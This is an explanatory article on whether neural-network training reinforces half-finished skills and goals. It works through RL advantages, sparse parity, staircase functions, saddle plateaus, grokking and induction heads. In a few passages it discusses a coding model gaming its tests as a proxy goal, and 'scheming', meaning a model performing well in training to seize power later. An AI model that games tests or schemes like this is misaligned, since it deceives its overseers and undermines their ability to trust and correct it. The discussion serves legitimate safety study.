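# Are partly useful skills and goals reinforced during AI training?

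## What does it mean to reinforce a partly useful skill or goal?

Today's AI models are neural networks, which get their abilities from training. Training adjusts a network's many internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time so that the model scores better on some measure. Each adjustment depends on how well the model performs now, not on how well it might perform a million steps later. Yet many skills are conjunctive, meaning that they work only if every part works. For example, a proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one bad line may not run. If half of such a skill scores no better than none of it, it is unclear why training would build the first half. The same question applies to goals. Some researchers worry that a model could acquire harmful goals in stages, while others doubt that training would reinforce the early stages.

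Critics of natural selection raised this puzzle before computers existed, asking what use half an eye could be. St John's College, Cambridge, in *'On the Genesis of Species', by St George Jackson Mivart (1871)*, counts Mivart's version among the few concrete objections to Charles Darwin's theory. Darwin had already answered in *On the Origin of Species*, in a chapter reproduced by the TalkOrigins Archive, that simpler eyes could form a series, "each grade being useful to its possessor", and that an organ could begin with one function and end up with another. Biologists later tested this idea on self-copying computer programs by rewarding simpler functions along the way.

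### How one update works

Gradient descent on fixed data is the simpler of the two kinds of training discussed here. For a language model, the data are text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that measures how bad those predictions are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the standard form, which adds up the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. A token adds about 4.6 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5.

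The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one slope for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly and all the others stayed put. An update then moves every weight at once, a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The procedure measures each weight separately but changes them all at once. This matters a lot when two weights are useful only in combination.

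In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts, and a grader gives each one a number called the reward. In Lambert's first example, a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is the prompt, and the action is usually the whole answer. The goal is to maximise J, the average reward over prompts and sampled answers.

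Policy-gradient methods can estimate the slope of J even when the grader is a piece of software that marks finished text. They use the fact that the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which makes sampled attempts enough to estimate the slope of J. For each attempt, the algorithm computes the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. It multiplies this direction by a measure of how good the attempt was, averages over the attempts, and moves the weights a small step along the result.

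The usual measure is the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the model's average reward on the same prompt. Lambert explains that subtracting the average makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing the expected gradient. One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on exploration in RL, concludes that training reinforces attempts with positive advantage, suppresses those with negative advantage, and hardly changes the model when advantages are near zero.

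Reinforcement in this sense is relative to the model's average reward. Training makes an answer with a reward of 0.5 more likely while the average is 0.2, but less likely once the average reaches 0.8. A partial reward can therefore reinforce a half-finished skill only early in training, while the average is still below that reward.

### Three questions under one name

People who disagree about whether training reinforces partial solutions are often answering different questions.

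Some people who ask this question want to know whether the grader gives any reward for a partly correct answer. Whoever writes the reward function decides this, and anyone can find out by reading the code. A checker for mathematics problems may give 1 for the right final answer and 0 for everything else, which is an outcome reward, or it may give a partial reward for an answer that meets some of the requirements.

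Experiments are needed to tell whether an internal part of a skill can grow stronger before the model's behaviour improves, because reading the code does not settle it. The standard laboratory case is sparse parity. The input is a long string of bits, and the right output depends on whether an odd or an even number of bits in a small hidden subset are on. Knowing all but one of the hidden bits does not help in guessing the output. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn such functions, summarises a 2022 result in which standard networks learned parities in a sharp transition. The transition resulted from the gradual growth of a "Fourier gap", roughly a statistical difference between the inputs that matter and those that do not. This growth was not visible in the loss curve. Training here strengthened the ingredients of a partial solution even though the partial solution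 did not improve the output.

Reinforcement is harder to define for goals, because no grader scores a goal directly. A goal here means something inside a model that steers its behaviour toward a certain result across many situations. Reward acts on it only through the answers it leads to. Suppose a model is learning to write software, graded by automatic tests, and picks up a tendency to make the tests pass rather than to make the software correct. This is a proxy goal, which differs from the intended goal but goes with good scores in training. It earns full reward every time the tests pass, so the half-an-eye worry does not apply to it. Now suppose a model has the faint beginnings of a long-range aim that changes none of its answers. A change in the weights that alters no output has a slope of zero, so reward neither strengthens nor weakens the aim. Most of the argument is about aims between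 these two cases.

### A skill with two parts

Suppose a task requires the model to choose the right method and then to carry it out without a slip. The model manages the choice with probability p and the execution with probability q, independently of each other. One adjustable parameter sets each probability through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The grader gives 1 if both parts work and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is J = pq. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1−p), and the slope of J in the first parameter is therefore

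∂J/∂a = p(1−p)q.

With p = q = 0.01 this comes to 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0001.

The formula is easier to interpret as p × (q − pq). Attempts with the right method succeed at rate q, and attempts in general succeed at rate pq, so q − pq is the advantage of choosing the right method. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) derives the same form for a class of simplified policies, where the push on an output is its probability times its advantage. In the example, both factors are tiny because the right method is rarely chosen and, even when chosen, is rarely executed without errors.

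Nearly all of that 0.0001 comes from the one attempt in 10,000 where everything works. Far more often, the model chooses the right method but then makes a mistake. Such an attempt scores 0, which is slightly below average, so the update makes the right method very slightly less likely. Even though a partly correct answer earns nothing, the method is still weakly reinforced on balance because every successful attempt uses it.

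Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. If the rewards for a model's attempts at a prompt barely vary, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even when the average reward is far below the best possible. They then used GPT-2 and T5 to look for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks. Three of its seven datasets contained a considerable number of these prompts, and RL did little to raise the rewards on those prompts. These are small, old models, but the theorem does not depend on model size.

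A designer can also reward each part directly. With half credit for each, the expected reward becomes (p + q)/2, and the slope in the first parameter becomes p(1−p)/2, or about 0.005. That slope is 50 times larger than before and no longer depends on q. Shang and colleagues used this design on a language model, giving 0.5 for each of two instructions the model followed, and found that it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

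The part may also be useful for something else. If the grader is still strict but q is already 0.9 because the model learned careful execution on other tasks, the slope is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.009, which is 90 times the original figure. Language models are usually closer to this case than to the bare case, because RL starts from a base model that, as Lambert points out, already has many capabilities from earlier training on text.

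| Situation | Slope for the first part | Relative size | Training time until p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader, p = q = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | about 5,200 |
| Half credit per part, p = q = 0.01 | 0.005 | 50 | about 220 |
| Strict grader, p = 0.01, q = 0.9 | 0.009 | 90 | about 120 |

The times assume exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and continuous rather than stepwise change, with q fixed at 0.9 in the bottom row. Half credit reinforces the first part more than the strict grader does only while q is below 0.5. Above that, the strict grader reinforces it more, because success on the first part then usually earns the whole reward.

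The top row also shows how an internal part can grow before the success rate visibly rises. About 3,850 of the row's 5,200 units of time go into raising each part from 1 percent to 2 percent. During that time, the success rate rises only from 0.01 percent to 0.04 percent, which looks flat on an ordinary chart. Researchers call such a stretch a plateau. Real RL is noisier because it estimates the slope from samples. With groups of 16 attempts, about 99.8 percent of the groups at the start would contain no success and so would produce no update.

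If a model trains on fixed data containing worked answers with both parts written out, the loss on such an answer is −log(pq) = −log p − log q, so each part has its own term. The push on the first parameter is then 1−p, or 0.99, whatever the value of q, which is 10,000 times the push under the strict grader. Razin and colleagues likewise report that the gradient on labelled examples need not vanish where the reward gradient does. On some datasets, after initial training on examples for only 1 percent of the prompts, RL reached 96 percent of the reward it reached with examples for all of them. The loss separates this way only if the data spell out each part. In sparse parity, the data contain only the final answer, so the network has to find the parts internally and the loss does not separate.

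### When both slopes are zero

A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so in the example above each part always gets some push. This changes if the two probabilities are replaced with plain weights u and v, so that J = uv, and both weights start at zero. The slope in u is v, and the slope in v is u, so both slopes are zero. Raising either weight alone leaves J at zero, although raising both to 0.1 would raise J to 0.01. Gradient training that starts exactly there never changes either weight. Scheming means performing well in training in order to gain power later for the model's own goals. One argument against it is that the parts of such a goal are in exactly this position.

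The point u = v = 0 is a saddle because J rises if the two weights move in the same direction, falls if they move in opposite directions, and doesn't change if only one moves. Such products are common in neural networks because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights. But networks normally start from small random weights rather than exact zeros, so the saddle delays training instead of stopping it. From u = v = 0.01, both weights grow exponentially and reach 1 after about 4.6 units of time. With three weights in the product, J = uvw, growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 99 units.

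*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) worked out this behaviour for deep linear networks, simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add, and found long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. Networks closer to those in use behave similarly when their starting weights are small. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), training stays near the saddle at the origin until it reaches a direction of escape, and then the loss drops suddenly. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) attributes part of the delay to depth. The gradient is scaled by the product of the layers' gains, which are small when the network starts near zero, so the gradient is smaller in deeper networks.

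## Does gradient descent reward one part of a skill on its own?

In a product such as J = uvw, gradient descent strengthens each part in proportion to the product of the others. To test whether whole networks behave this way, researchers train them on artificial tasks for which the researchers already know every part of the right answer.

### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is about as harsh as a conjunctive skill can be. Each of the d bits is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of the k hidden bits, which is +1 when an even number of them are −1. If the hidden bits are the first three, the label is x1x2x3.

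Knowing all but one of the hidden bits doesn't help predict the label, because the missing bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the others are, and flipping it flips the label. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay for AI safety researchers, describes this as a lack of incremental pathways. The parities of two subsets are uncorrelated even if the subsets differ in only one bit.

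The examples contain enough information to identify the hidden subset. With 30 bits, four of them hidden, there are 27,405 possible subsets. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a few dozen examples are almost always enough. According to the essay, a student who knows some linear algebra can find a hidden subset of any size from about 2d examples, because each example gives one linear equation about which bits are in the subset. The difficulty comes from learning by small corrections to a current guess.

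### What happens during the plateau

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on small versions of the task, with up to 30 bits and up to four hidden ones. These included ordinary two-layer networks of widely varying width, single neurons with unusual response curves, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Accuracy typically stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then jumped to 100 percent, the sharp transition mentioned earlier. The number of steps before the jump grew roughly as d^O(k), meaning d raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical minimum for methods that learn only from noisy averages over examples.

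Barak and colleagues found evidence that distinguishes gradient descent from blind search, which could produce the same curve. A program that tried random subsets until it hit the right one would also score 50 percent until its sudden success, and it would also need about d^k tries. Its chance of success in the next thousand steps would be the same late in the plateau as at the start, and the initial weights would make no difference. The actual times to success did not follow this pattern and depended heavily on the initial weights. The weights also moved further from their starting values during the plateau.

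### The Fourier gap

The reason lies in the gradient of a single neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In the common ReLU design, it outputs the sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and it counts as active in the positive case. Early in training the network's total output is close to zero, so the loss falls when the neuron's output lines up with the label. Apart from a constant factor, the push on the weight of input i is

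push on wᵢ = average of (label × xᵢ), counting examples where the neuron is inactive as zero.

Suppose there are four hidden bits, so the label is x1x2x3x4. For a relevant input such as x1, the product in the formula is x1 × x1x2x3x4. Since x1 × x1 is always 1, this reduces to x2x3x4, a product of three bits. For an irrelevant input such as x9, nothing cancels, so the product is x1x2x3x4x9, which has five bits. With k hidden bits, the push on a weight therefore measures how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with a product of k − 1 bits if the input is relevant, or k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant.

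Mathematicians call such correlations Fourier coefficients. A neuron's activity depends on a sum over all the bits, so it correlates only weakly with any particular product, and the correlation gets weaker as the product includes more bits, as long as k is small compared with d. The difference between the two pushes is the Fourier gap.

The coefficients can be calculated exactly for a neuron that has equal weights on 101 bits and is active when more than half of them are +1. The push is about 0.0004 on each of the four relevant weights and about 0.000012 on each of the 97 irrelevant ones. It is therefore 32 times larger on the relevant weights, even though the network's accuracy is at chance. The sign of the neuron's outgoing weight determines whether the push is up or down, so the weights of different neurons move in different directions.

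Random noise can easily hide a push of 0.0004. Each example contributes 0, +1 or −1, so the average over B examples has a random error of about 0.7/√B. That error shrinks to the size of the push at about three million examples. The number of examples needed grows as d^(k−1), so a few extra hidden bits make the plateau much longer.

Accuracy doesn't change because it depends on all the relevant weights at once. The output of a neuron with a smooth response curve includes an x1x2x3x4 term, whose coefficient is roughly proportional to w1w2w3w4. If each weight starts at 0.1, their product is 0.0001. Doubling all four weights multiplies that product by 16, to only 0.0016.

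Gradient descent therefore reinforces one part of a parity, but only through these faint traces of the other parts. The proof by Barak and colleagues for ordinary two-layer networks uses a single large gradient step on the first layer, computed from d^O(k) examples. The evidence that networks also succeed with small batches and many steps is experimental.

### Staircases and leaps

The label in sparse parity depends on the hidden bits only through their full product. Other targets also contain the smaller products. Two targets on the same three bits show the difference:

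- x1x2x3
- x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

The longer function is a staircase function, in which each term multiplies the one before it by a new variable. Its three terms are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so learning any one of them lowers the average squared error by 1, whether or not the network has learned the others. A network that always predicts zero has an error of 3. Learning the x1 term lowers it to 2, learning the x1x2 term lowers it to 1, and learning the last term lowers it to 0.

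Learning x1 also makes x2 easier to learn, because the term x1x2 pushes on the weight of x2 in proportion to the weight of x1, which is no longer small. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this kind of help with a quantity they call the leap. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any single term adds when the target's terms are put in the order that keeps this number as small as possible. It is 1 for x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, where each term adds one variable, and 3 for x1x2x3 alone, where a single term adds all three.

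The paper's central claim is that SGD needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps to learn such a target. Each step updates about d weights per neuron, so the total computation is about d^max(leap, 2). For d = 100, this gives the following orders of magnitude.

| Target | Leap | Steps | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
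| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the figures are useful for comparing rows but not for predicting training times. The last two rows differ only in whether the target includes the product of the first three variables. Adding that term cuts the estimated training time for the six-variable product by a factor of about a million. The target can therefore leave some parts unrewarded, as long as it breaks up the largest jump.

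In its general form the bound is a conjecture, and it comes with several conditions:

- The inputs are independent, and each is either a fair ±1 coin flip or drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).
- The target depends on a fixed number of inputs, however large d becomes.
- The network is fully connected, and its random initial weights favour no direction.
- Every step uses a new example, and the loss is the squared error.

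Even then, the conjecture allows for rare exceptions when the terms of the target have particular coefficients.

Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower result, for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and nested products in which every new term is a leap of at least 2. The proof also requires training one layer at a time and keeping the weights within set limits. For coin-flip inputs, the same three researchers had shown in 2022 that a two-layer network can learn a four-variable staircase in about d steps, but cannot learn the four-variable product on its own that quickly. They also show that, for coin-flip inputs, any method relying on noisy averages needs a number of queries that grows as d^leap. This lower bound supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because SGD on single examples is not exactly such a method.

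The condition on the network is needed because, according to proofs cited by Abbe and colleagues, SGD on specially constructed networks can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, including the linear algebra that solves parity. Given these constructions, *The subset parity learning problem* goes too far when it sketches a proof that no network of manageable size, whatever its architecture, can learn the parity of a randomly chosen subset of any size in a reasonable time. The sketch does work for training that uses only noisy averages over examples. With 100 bits there are about 10^30 possible subsets, and for nearly all of them the noise swamps the signal that points to the right subset.

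The number of examples needed also depends on using a new one at every step. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network that reuses its examples could learn from about d^max(leap/2, 1) of them. For x1x2x3 with d = 100, that would be 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

### From saddle to saddle

When a target contains several leaps, training has several plateaus, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The network first puts weight on the variables in the lowest term and fits that term, so the loss drops. It then stays near a new saddle, where it has fitted the earlier terms but has almost no weight on the variables of the next one. The loss drops again once those weights have grown large enough.

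Abbe and colleagues showed this with a network of 300 neurons and 100 coin-flip inputs. The target had four terms: x1, the product of the first 5 variables, the product of the first 9, and the product of the first 14. These make leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, matching the formula. They also trained five-layer networks on x1 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 with 50, 100, 200 and 400 inputs. The plateaus stood out more as the number of inputs grew, because escaping the saddles took up more of the training.

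This is simplest in two-layer linear networks, where the relation between inputs and outputs splits into independent patterns, each with its own strength. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a theorem for the case where the weights start at a very small scale ρ. Near each saddle, the network's predictions barely change while the next pattern grows from a size of about ρ. This wait is proportional to log(1/ρ), but the duration of the jump that follows doesn't depend on ρ. Reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles only the wait. A pattern half as strong as another takes twice as long to appear.

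According to another result by Abbe and colleagues, a network partway through a plateau has learned very little of a skill that it could use. In their setting, if training of a narrow network's first layer stops well before the plateau would end, then even with the best possible second layer, the network explains at most about log(d)/d^k of the variation in a target that is a single product of k variables. For d = 100 and k = 3, this is about five parts in a million. The weights on the relevant variables have begun to move, but they do not yet form a working component that another layer could use.

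### When the inputs are not independent

Parity gives no partial credit because the bits are fair and independent. Suppose instead that each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, and the label is still x1x2x3. Always guessing +1 is right 56 percent of the time, guessing x1 62.5 percent, guessing x1x2 75 percent, and guessing x1x2x3 100 percent. Each part of the skill now improves accuracy, although parity with fair bits is the hardest kind of conjunctive skill.

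Bardone and Goldt (2024) studied a related effect in *Sliding Down the Stairs*. They trained networks to tell random noise from inputs with two hidden directions. Along the first direction, the inputs vary more than noise does, which can be detected from statistics on pairs of input coordinates. Along the second, they tend toward two opposite values, which can only be detected from statistics on four coordinates at a time. Each input's position along each direction is set by a separate hidden number, called a latent variable.

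If the latent variables are independent, a single neuron can find the easy direction from about d log² d examples, but even d³ examples are not enough for the hard direction at the small learning rates the proof covers. If the latent variables are positively correlated, about d log² d examples are enough for both directions. For d = 100, ignoring constants, d³ is a million and d log² d is about 2,100. In simulations, two-layer networks with 128 inputs showed signs of learning the hard direction after about 10,000 steps when the latent variables were correlated, and after about a million steps when they were not.

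The correlation between the latent variables helps by adding a term to the gradient. At first, the neuron's weights overlap with each direction by only about 1/√d, or 0.1 when d is 100. Without the correlation, the push toward the hard direction is proportional to the cube of the overlap with that direction, which is about 0.001. The correlation adds a push toward the hard direction that is proportional to the overlap with the easy one, which starts at about 0.1 and grows quickly, so progress on the easy direction directly drives progress on the hard one. Making the two directions more alike while keeping the latent variables independent did not have this effect.

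Bardone and Goldt also trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The loss fell smoothly, much as it did in the correlated version, without the plateaus of the independent one. The resemblance suggests that such correlations help networks learn from natural images, though other properties of photographs could also explain the smooth fall.

### Deeper networks

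Most of the proofs concern networks with one or two layers. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* is one exception. It calculates how long the first plateau lasts in a network of any fixed depth. The delay depends on how many layers start with small weights. Two or three such layers give the same kind of delay as the products uv and uvw, respectively. With four, halving the scale of the starting weights makes the delay about four times as long. Adding layers with weights of normal size changes the delay only by a constant factor.

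The theory requires the target to correlate at least slightly with individual inputs, so it applies to targets with a simple first part but not to parity. When a network has a single output and the target contains several features, the features leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the data fix in advance. The first drop in the loss may therefore come from a mixture of several parts of a skill, which makes it risky to identify individual parts from a loss curve.

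Later plateaus are harder to analyse. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies saddles where some neurons are in use and the rest have weights close to zero. For a broad class of networks, it proves that training that starts close enough to such a saddle stays nearby for a long time. Meanwhile, the unused neurons' weights stay small but settle into a fixed direction that correlates with the remaining error. This is a form of early reinforcement, because these weights turn in a useful direction before they are large enough to affect the output. In experiments, training then moved on to another saddle of the same type. Kumar and Haupt say that a proof for the whole course of training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

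Deeper networks can also learn longer staircases. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies targets where each new term combines a few earlier terms. With eight bits, the target could contain x1x2, x3x4, x5x6 and x7x8, then the products of the first four and the last four bits, and finally the product of all eight. A network with about one layer per level can learn such a target efficiently by combining the terms it already has and keeping the combinations that occur in the target. Networks of fixed depth cannot even approximate such functions when the number of bits is large, if their response curves are smooth and their weights are not too big. In these targets, the number of relevant bits can grow with the input, which the leap bound does not allow.

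The positive result depends on an unusual training method that adjusts the network layer by layer and one coordinate at a time, so it does not show that ordinary gradient descent on all layers at once would find the same solution. Even a leap of 1 may not be enough when many inputs matter. Abbe and colleagues give an example in which easy terms reveal every relevant variable, but the network must still build a large parity from those variables, which could be very hard.

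### How far this reaches

None of these theorems predicts how a language model will learn a particular skill. They assume small or specially trained networks and inputs from simple random distributions, and most of their bounds on training time describe what happens as d grows very large. The experiments go somewhat further, to transformers trained on short parities, five-layer networks trained on staircase functions, and a two-layer network trained on photographs. Computing the leap of next-word prediction would require writing the task as a sum of known terms, which nobody knows how to do for natural text.

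The mechanism applies more widely than the bounds do. In any network that multiplies weights together, learning an easier term can speed up learning a harder one that shares some of its weights. Text probably has many such easier terms, because words are strongly correlated and a model that has learned part of a pattern can usually predict the next word a little better. This is an inference from the small cases, and some skills in text may still be more like parity.

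*The subset parity learning problem* also warns against reading the parity results as a limit on what language models can do. A model that has learned linear algebra from textbooks could solve a parity problem in its prompt by working through the equations, without any gradient updates on parity examples. The essay compares this to a curriculum, in which training on other material supplies the intermediate steps that the parity labels lack.

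## Do sudden jumps in ability hide gradual learning?

In sparse parity, the weights moved in useful directions long before accuracy improved. Researchers have found similar hidden progress in networks that learn arithmetic and in language models, where whole abilities can seem to appear suddenly. Such findings can support the weaker claim that the right measurements would have shown progress before the jump, or the stronger claim that the early parts of an ability were already useful, meaning that they improved the score that training optimises. Sparse parity supports the weaker claim much better, since a network partway through the plateau can do almost nothing with what it has learned.

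### Grokking

In grokking, a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such addition works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 comes out as 37. The researchers trained a network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

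Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its weights. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the two angles using trigonometric identities. It then scores every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.

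The network they studied most closely used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would hardly be enough, because with k = 14 alone, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, while the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. If all five waves count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 only about 1.4. As a check, the researchers deleted everything from the output except these five waves, and the loss fell by 70 percent. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss considerably.

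Knowing the method gave the researchers two measures for earlier stages of training. One is the loss when only the five waves remain in the output, which falls as the circuit (the set of weights that together carry out the method) takes shape. The other is the loss on the training pairs when the five waves are removed, which rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Loss with only the five waves | Training loss without the five waves |
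|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 passes while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related kinds of arithmetic, attributes the delay to interference from the network's memorised answers, which added noise on unseen pairs and drowned out the circuit until the memorised part had shrunk.

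The half-built circuit was useful as well as measurable, though it did not yet improve accuracy on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps counteracting the shrinkage. The finished circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. As the circuit formed, the network shifted smoothly from memory to the circuit in handling the training pairs, and the sum of its squared weights fell, which suggests that weight decay drove the change. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. Training optimised for low training loss together with small weights, and this combination was improving even while accuracy on unseen pairs, which training does not optimise, stayed flat.

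*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, says that this picture of two competing circuits correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data. The survey also notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. At pass 5,000, nobody would have known which five waves to look for. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

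### Induction heads

Induction heads are a well-studied mechanism in language models that needs several parts. An attention head is a transformer component that, at each token, selects earlier tokens and carries information forward from them. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

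*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the basic version, which needs two heads in different layers. At each position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer stores which token came just before. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position whose stored token is "Ada" and copies the token there, "Lovelace", to the output. A model with only one of the two heads cannot do this.

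In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a task that requires induction heads. Each example showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. The researchers shuffled the labels for every example, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy first settled at about 50 percent, then jumped to 99.99 percent as the induction heads formed. Guessing at random among the five possible labels would be right 20 percent of the time. During the plateau, the network had already learned to choose between the two labels shown, a partial solution that improves accuracy on its own.

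To find out what caused the jump, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed one part of the mechanism in its finished form from the first training step and trained the rest. They took the idea from a toy model, a product of three sets of numbers much like J = uvw. When two of the three are clamped, the plateau disappears and training adjusts the third smoothly from the start.

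The transformer behaved much the same way:

- With only the previous-token head's attention clamped, the loss curve kept roughly its original shape.
- With that head's whole contribution clamped, the drop took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.
- With everything clamped except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly.
- With everything clamped except the matching of the current character to the earlier one, the curve was also close to smooth.

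Singh and colleagues concluded that the previous-token head, the matching and the copying interact to produce the jump. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. More kinds of character slowed the matching, more labels slowed the copying, and either change delayed the jump.

Clamping measures how fast one part forms when the other parts are already finished, which is when that part is most useful. In ordinary training the other parts are unfinished too, so training reinforces each part much more weakly. The experiment is good evidence that the parts' effects multiply, but it does not show that any part helped on its own, and Singh and colleagues presume that neither head does.

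In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bottleneck in language models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. On a prompt that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers recorded which tokens the attention heads focused on after the jump, then imposed the patterns of the 16 most influential heads on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the later performance.

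The earlier checkpoint therefore already had nearly everything else it needed. But late in training the checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the experiment does not show how long the other parts had been ready. Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small transformer to compute 16 different parities of three bits each. The loss fell in jumps, and one jump they examined closely came from two heads learning together which bits one of the parities used. When the researchers biased the attention toward the right bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the hard part for this network was finding the relevant bits rather than combining them.

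### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The jumps described so far happen within a single training run, but the better-known dispute is about jumps between small and large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (weights). On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, while Google's PaLM did better than chance at 540 billion.

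Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and the answer counts only if every step is right. The chance of a fully correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
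|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 0.50 to 0.80 has improved a lot, but its score on the whole task only rises from almost nothing to 11 percent. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 then more than triples the score. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model at 0.50 per step would have about a 91 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a researcher could easily conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but they found that the approximation matches the general shape of the published curves.

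Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, while a score that counted how many edits it would take to correct an answer improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest models performed above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a multiple-choice question 1 point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and 0 otherwise. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

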